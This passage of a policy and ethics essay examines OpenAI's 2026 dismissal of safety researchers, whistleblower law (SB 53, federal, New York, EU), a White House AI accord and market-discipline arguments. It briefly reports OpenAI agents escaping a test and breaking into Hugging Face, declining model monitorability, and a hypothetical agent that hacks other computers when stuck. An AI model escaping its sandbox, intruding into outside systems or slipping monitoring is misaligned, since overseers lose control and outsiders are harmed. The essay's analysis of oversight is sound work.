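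OpenAI had some reason to worry about security. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position will be strict about model designs, and it can hardly publish the details of a design to prove that someone leaked it. But the same secrecy would protect a company that had dismissed people on a pretext.

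On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Koch and the two co-authors say OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The criticism is fair if Korbak's account is right, but it doesn't distinguish METR from other outsiders. OpenAI had appointed METR to investigate, whereas nobody has shown that it gave Greenblatt a similar role in the matters he discussed with the three.

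The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. In its statement of 9 October, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which suggests it had not given up on them. Fear among staff is harder to measure. Wang wrote that the message to those who remained was to expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. A dismissal can frighten staff in this way even if the employer had a good reason, as long as the reason stays secret.

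### The questions from Congress

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They wanted to know whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin counts eleven sets of questions, and answers were due by 13 November. By early December there was no public sign of a reply, or of a lawsuit by the researchers.

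Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the July incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

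If accurate, the report is more direct evidence about the market assumption than the dismissals are. Competition gave executives a reason to hurry, and the two employees knew of a weakness that neither customers nor legislators could see. Friedman wanted legislators to deal with harms to outsiders, but Casar could not ask about a warning he had not heard of. The evidence is third-hand, however, and executives who rejected one request for more monitoring may have had other safeguards in mind.

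At a New York City Council hearing that month, a whistleblower named Coxon called AI companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Public testimony avoids the ambiguity of a private chat because everyone can see what the witness disclosed.

### How the case compares with BART

| | BART, 1972 | OpenAI, 2026 |
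|---|---|---|
| Employer | Public agency with no competing railway | Private company with strong competitors |
| Employees' concern | Poor supervision of the train controls | Falling monitorability, and access for outside auditors |
| Outside experts | A consultant whom the engineers apparently engaged themselves | METR, which OpenAI brought in, and reportedly Greenblatt |
| Alleged breach | Disloyalty and leaking a report to the press | Mishandling sensitive information |
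| Employees' reply | Denied the leak, and falsely denied prompting a director to act | Deny leaking or sharing confidential information |
| Written reasons | None | None for Korbak, by his account |
| Independent findings | Two state inquiries criticised the project | None on the dismissals by early December |

In both cases the employer talked about conduct and trust while the employees' supporters talked about danger. BART's managers denied that the train controls had the problems the engineers described. OpenAI's leaders, however, largely agreed with the researchers about monitoring, and the dispute was over who could discuss the problem with whom. Korbak and colleagues quoted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". In its reply to them, OpenAI accepted that the whole industry had to commit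 to preserving it.

It is therefore doubtful that the OpenAI researchers were whistleblowers. Hjortsvang, Bruder and Blankenzee knew they were going around their managers. The three OpenAI researchers say they were doing their jobs with their superiors' knowledge, and an employee who briefs an investigator because her employer told her to has not gone outside the normal chain of command. Their published letter revealed no new danger. They may have been punished for disclosure, or dismissed for carelessness or worse, but by their own account they did not intend to expose anything.

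Korbak's dealings with METR are easier to defend than the BART engineers' dealings with their consultant, Edward Burfine, because OpenAI itself had chosen METR. The chats with Greenblatt look more like the BART case. But Burfine presented his criticisms at a public meeting, where BART's contractors could answer them, while nobody has published the messages to Greenblatt, and some may no longer exist.

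Engineers could describe the danger to BART's passengers fairly precisely, and the crash at Fremont injured several passengers. Korbak and colleagues warned that "something truly catastrophic" becomes more likely if safety researchers cannot speak freely. Such a catastrophe would be far worse than the crash but is much harder to estimate. Larger stakes strengthen the arguments for both disclosure and secrecy, since a leaked memo about train controls could embarrass BART, while a leaked model design might help someone build an AI system that nobody can monitor.

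The OpenAI researchers could not bring the constitutional claim that the BART engineers made, because OpenAI is a private company.

OpenAI has not identified the information it says the three researchers mishandled or the rules it says they broke. The researchers mention rumours that they shared a board-level memo, and say that nobody at the company asked them about it. Wang's explanation involves a misdirected email, while the other two researchers' explanations involve outside organisations, and it is unclear why OpenAI dismissed all three together. A shared chat could be the connection, or the company may have found unrelated faults in three people it wanted to remove. A confident verdict for either side would be premature until someone with the power to demand documents, as the BART inquiries had, examines the case.

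### What the IEEE and ACM codes would have required

The IEEE's code requires members to disclose dangers, and a model that is becoming harder to monitor plausibly counts as one. But senior people at OpenAI already knew, and the code does not specify whom to tell, so the researchers had arguably complied before they spoke to anyone outside the company. The code also has no rule on employers' secrets, so Korbak could not have used it to decide how much to tell METR.

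ACM's code would have been more useful to the researchers because it covers confidentiality, but also riskier, because it allows confidential evidence of wrongdoing to be disclosed only to appropriate authorities. METR would probably qualify as an appropriate authority for anything connected with the July incident, because OpenAI had asked it to investigate, but Greenblatt probably would not. If the chats contained model designs, the code would count against the researchers even if they meant well, but if the chats contained only general discussion of monitoring, the researchers broke no duty of confidentiality.

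Wang's case depends on a different rule, the ACM's, which permits people to use computer systems only when they have authorisation or the public good compels it. By her account, she had permission, tried to give it up, and admitted her mistake at once. It is hard to see what more a code could require. If OpenAI has evidence that she read the executive's messages deliberately, she would need to show that the public good required it, which she has never argued.

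The two employees who warned about monitoring before July fit the codes best, because they noticed a possible danger and reported it to people who could act. When executives replied that testing had to move fast, the employees came close to the point where, under ACM's code, whistleblowing may become necessary. To blow the whistle, they would have had to find an authority that could understand the problem and keep the technical details safe.

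The three researchers cited no professional code in their letter. A code might have helped them explain themselves by giving them something to appeal to other than OpenAI's mission and its former working habits. News coverage of the dismissals doesn't mention a statement by the IEEE, ACM or NSPE, although a society could have commented without reporters noticing. A society could state general principles, as the IEEE did in its 1975 brief in the BART case, without knowing what was in the researchers' Signal chats.

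## AI disclosure laws, company pledges and the market argument

A whistleblower statute might have given the three OpenAI researchers a claim in court, which a statement from the IEEE would not have done. But most American whistleblower statutes protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. The statutes for private industries generally do not cover warnings about AI safety.

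In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that this might happen and warned a government agency.

Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, or by making more of the dangers illegal so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports about them. California has done some of both.

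### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false statements about such risks. All the companies covered must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

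Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee who reports a violation is protected. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counts this as the act's major success. For the first time, an employee who knows that her company's published safety claims are misleading can report this with legal protection, though only to the authorities or inside the company.

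The act also protects some reports of danger where the company has broken no law. This protection is much narrower, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean a large part of the staff or just a safety team. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by interpreting it generously.

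The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, so even a large cyberattack does not count if a person directs it.

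An employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include newspapers or outside safety organisations. According to the text that FindLaw reproduces, companies may not use contracts to prevent the permitted reports. An agreement as broad as OpenAI's of 2024 would therefore now be unlawful insofar as it stopped a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general.

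Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to board members every quarter. The updates and board reports would have helped Holger Hjortsvang, whose five memos about BART's train controls never got a written answer.

The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can win damages and legal fees and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule matters a great deal in disputes like OpenAI's, where the employer gives another reason for the dismissal and outsiders cannot check it.

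San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators weakened the bill before it passed, cutting the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropping outside audits. The act may also apply to few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as developers above the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer.

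### The federal bill, New York and Europe

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used this standard for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the original bill had most of what a strong law needs, but they proposed changes to every major part of it.

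Neither version had become law by the start of December 2026. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the bill in October. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new AI safety laws since the industry's appeals in September.

New York's general whistleblower law, though not written with AI in mind, already provides the protections that the federal bill would. It covers contractors and can protect a worker who reports a danger to only one person. But most staff at frontier AI companies work in California.

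The European Union mostly ties whistleblower protection to breaches of law. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. That act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who reports that a company is ignoring a serious danger may be reporting a breach of the law.

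| | SB 53 | Federal bill and defence-bill amendment | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not enacted | In force | In force |
| Who has protection | All employees for violations; safety-related staff for catastrophic risks | Employees; contractors too under the amendment | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, and relatives who could suffer retaliation |
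| Which dangers | Violations, or risks to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property | Violations, or substantial and specific dangers | Violations, or substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of EU law |
| Protected channels | Managers, investigators inside the company, state and federal authorities | Inside the company and government | Supervisors and public bodies | Inside the company and public authorities; the public in limited cases |
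| Remedy | Lawsuit, with the burden of proof on the company; $10,000 fine | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Lawsuit for reinstatement, back pay and damages | Burden of proof on the employer; national law sets the penalties |

Only the European rules protect someone who goes to the public, and they usually do so only after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger is imminent. This is roughly the order of steps that Richard De George gives.

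### A danger to forty people

Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco tests an AI agent that her company is about to release. When the agent gets stuck on a task, it sometimes breaks into other computers. She estimates that if this happened at an ambulance service, the delays could kill or seriously injure about 40 people and cause $100 million in damage. Her manager releases the agent anyway, and no law forbids it.

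SB 53 covers this kind of behaviour, because the agent commits a cyberattack without human oversight, but the harm is too small for her warning to be protected as a report of danger. She might do better to report a violation: if the company's published framework promised to fix such faults before release, she can report that it broke its promise. This gives companies a reason to publish vague frameworks, which leave employees with fewer violations to report.

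The threshold applies to the size of the possible incident, not the average harm. A fault with a 10 percent chance of hurting 200 people, or 20 on average, could therefore qualify, even though a fault almost certain to hurt 40 would not. Because the harm must come from a single incident, three separate failures that each hurt 40 people would not qualify either.

She might also be unsure how many people are in danger. If she could reasonably believe that the number was 60, SB 53 would protect her. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, engineers often cannot quantify a danger, let alone distinguish 40 casualties from 60. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage reports.

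The federal bill would protect her if Congress passed it, since a danger to 40 people is substantial and she can describe it specifically. A contractor who found the same fault would be protected only under the amended version. New York's law would protect either of them if they worked in the state. In Europe, she would have to argue that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk. That argument is plausible, but how large a risk must be to count as systemic is open to dispute.

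Protecting the engineer would not guarantee that anyone stopped the release. LawAI finds that even when a risk is above California's threshold, the attorney general has no clear power to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. A city can close a street to lorries once an engineer reports the danger, but it is much less clear who can withdraw an AI agent.

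### Company policies and the White House accord

AI companies also make their own promises. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy lists whom employees may approach and forbids retaliation against them. Such a policy can cover dangers that no statute does, including the fault in the ambulance example. But the company writes the policy, investigates the complaints and can change the rules, so the policy is least useful when senior managers are the problem.

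On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent outside auditor check them, and create board committees to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord said it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

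The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of these commitments mentions employees who report a danger.

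A professional code could also fairly be called "morally binding", but the accord is in some ways easier to enforce than a code. It has only six signatories, and anyone can see on 1 January whether each has announced an auditor, whereas breaches of a code often stay hidden. The White House also has other ways to pressure the signatories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the administration's current approach to new models as licensing in all but name.

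The accord is weaker in other ways. It names no penalty, whereas the IEEE can expel a member, though it rarely disciplines anyone. The accord binds only companies, so an engineer cannot cite it as her own duty when a manager tells her to ignore a fault. The companies also choose their own auditors. Anthropic's proposals for federal law, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, include ratings and an assignment system for evaluators, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. The proposals would also bar financial ties between a company and at least one of its evaluators.

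Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had made a related objection two weeks before the signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared independent monitoring of AI companies to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

California's SB 53 could give some of the accord's promises legal backing. If OpenAI wrote its new controls into the framework that the law requires and then ignored them, it would break state law, and any employee could report it with protection. A company could keep its promises purely moral by leaving them out of the framework.

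### The employees' letter and Amodei's change of mind

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. By contrast, the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter had asked their employers for permission to warn people.

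The policy researchers Fist and Khan assessed the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this automation would speed up AI's capabilities. The letter shows that worry about the pace is common among people with inside knowledge, but not that most of their colleagues agree or that a slower pace would make AI safer.

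Amodei took up the market argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His company, Anthropic, had been a test of one version of it. He recalled that Anthropic set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, and to get companies to compete on safety, which he called a "race to the top". But he also wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow down.

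At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation. According to a summary by VandeHei and Allen, it would require risk assessments and independent audits, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or releases. Amodei wrote that only law could "ensure universal compliance".

He also wants evaluators inside the companies, with the kind of access that employees have (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An evaluator who can see the test results herself depends less on an employee's willingness to risk a job. But she may need protection too, and LawAI notes that SB 53 gives outside evaluators none, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation.

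OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was "no path forward without regulation". Companies more often fight such limits. These leaders may support them because they know something about the dangers that outsiders do not, or because the rules would suit their companies.

### The case that the market already disciplines AI companies

A defender of markets can point out that AI companies have slowed down without a law requiring it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing sometimes means not training a model at all. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Companies that expect to sell to the same customers for decades have good reason not to release something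 that could ruin them.

Anthropic's success also supports the argument. Karpf (2026), who thinks Amodei should have less power, describes the company in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Anthropic has made caution part of its public identity for years, and this has not prevented its commercial success, though customers may have chosen its models for other reasons.

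Self-driving cars provide a longer record. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise lost its permits and much of its reputation, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Waymo, a rival with a better safety record, kept growing.

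Liability can hurt AI companies as well. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over AI and copyright. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them, but the count is easy to check. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, which is 150,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower. A legislator might reasonably conclude from this evidence that courts and customers already do more than a new agency would.

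These examples best support the market argument where people could see the harm and trace it to a company. Authors could identify their own books. A pedestrian's injuries were obvious, though California's regulators said Cruise had not at first told them that its car dragged her. The regulators then suspended Cruise's permits, so this example reflects public regulation as well as reputation. An AI system that makes a cyberattack slightly easier may leave no evidence of its role.

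Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most a quarter of the harm, however well the courts work. For disasters on that scale, the strongest deterrent that damages law can offer is the threat of bankruptcy.

### Why companies may not slow down alone

An invented example shows how competition can weaken even good liability rules. Two companies each have a model ready to release. Each could test its model for six more weeks, which would prevent $200 million of expected harm from that model to outsiders. A company that releases immediately expects to pay for 40 percent of that harm, or $80 million. If only one company delays, it loses $300 million as customers leave, and its rival gains $250 million. If both delay, each loses $50 million. The table shows one company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

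| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | −50 | −300 |
| **Company releases** | +170 | −80 |

Each company is $220 million better off releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and lose $80 million each, although they would have lost only $50 million each if both had waited.

Making each company pay for all the harm would not change this. Each would then expect to pay $200 million, but delaying would make sense only if it expected to pay more than $300 million. The gain from being first includes the rival's customers, and ordinary damages do not remove that gain.

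Trust would not help either, because each company gains most by releasing when it is sure the other will wait. This makes a merely moral promise to wait hard to keep. The earlier example of Ann and Ben, two engineers under pressure to sign for a dangerous boiler, was different because Ann preferred to refuse as long as Ben would too.

The result depends on customers switching quickly. If a company that delayed alone lost only $50 million, and its rival gained nothing, the company would delay to avoid $80 million in damages. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest competitive pressure is weaker than in the table. But both companies were under intense political scrutiny, and OpenAI halted its release the day before the White House meeting, so the delays are weak evidence of how companies would behave in an ordinary year.

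### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, said in September that AI companies do not need the government's help to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to control it. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but that make no sense for the many small custom models businesses use.

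Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million pays half. But a law can exempt small companies. At SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same cost would be 4 percent. An exemption leaves some danger uncovered because, as AI safety advocates have long warned, a small company can adapt a powerful model that anyone can download.

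Sacks is right that one company may slow down whenever it likes, but that does not solve the problem in the table, where each company wants to wait only if the other must. An agreement to wait might be illegal. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the accusation that the companies want antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". In its 1978 ruling on engineers' fees, the Supreme Court told industries that want an exception to competition law to ask Congress, which is roughly what Amodei has done. The request is therefore legitimate, but Congress still has to decide whether granting it would benefit the public.

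Some parts of Amodei's plan deserve more suspicion than others. Published assessments and independent audits give customers and legislators more information about a model, much as Kenneth Arrow hoped honest sellers would. A compulsory wait is more like a limit on output and could help whichever company is ahead when it begins. Amodei's motives do not determine whether either measure is a good idea. Karpf distrusts those motives as much as Sacks does, noting that Anthropic did not delay its plans to sell shares to the public, but he concludes that the government should regulate the industry more firmly.

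Some legislators want to do that partly by strengthening liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal agency limit how fast they improve their models. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three new federal proposals, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that similarly aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Someone who trusts markets to produce good outcomes could still support the liability provisions in both drafts.

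### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

Much of this dispute assumes that AI will change society as fast as its capabilities improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

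If AI is adopted slowly, the market has more time to work than Amodei fears. A hospital that takes three years to adopt an AI system can learn from the mistakes of the first hospitals to use it, and injured patients can sue before the system is widely used. Legislators also have time to find out what the dangers are.

Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of existing institutions and a broad set of defences against AI's risks, and do not conclude that the market is enough. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. A hospital that keeps a manual backup for its dispatch software does not need to trust the software's maker completely, but it has to know what kinds of failure to prepare for. The maker's engineers will often be the first to discover them.

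Slow adoption also offers less protection from dangers that arise before a product has customers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still in a test environment.
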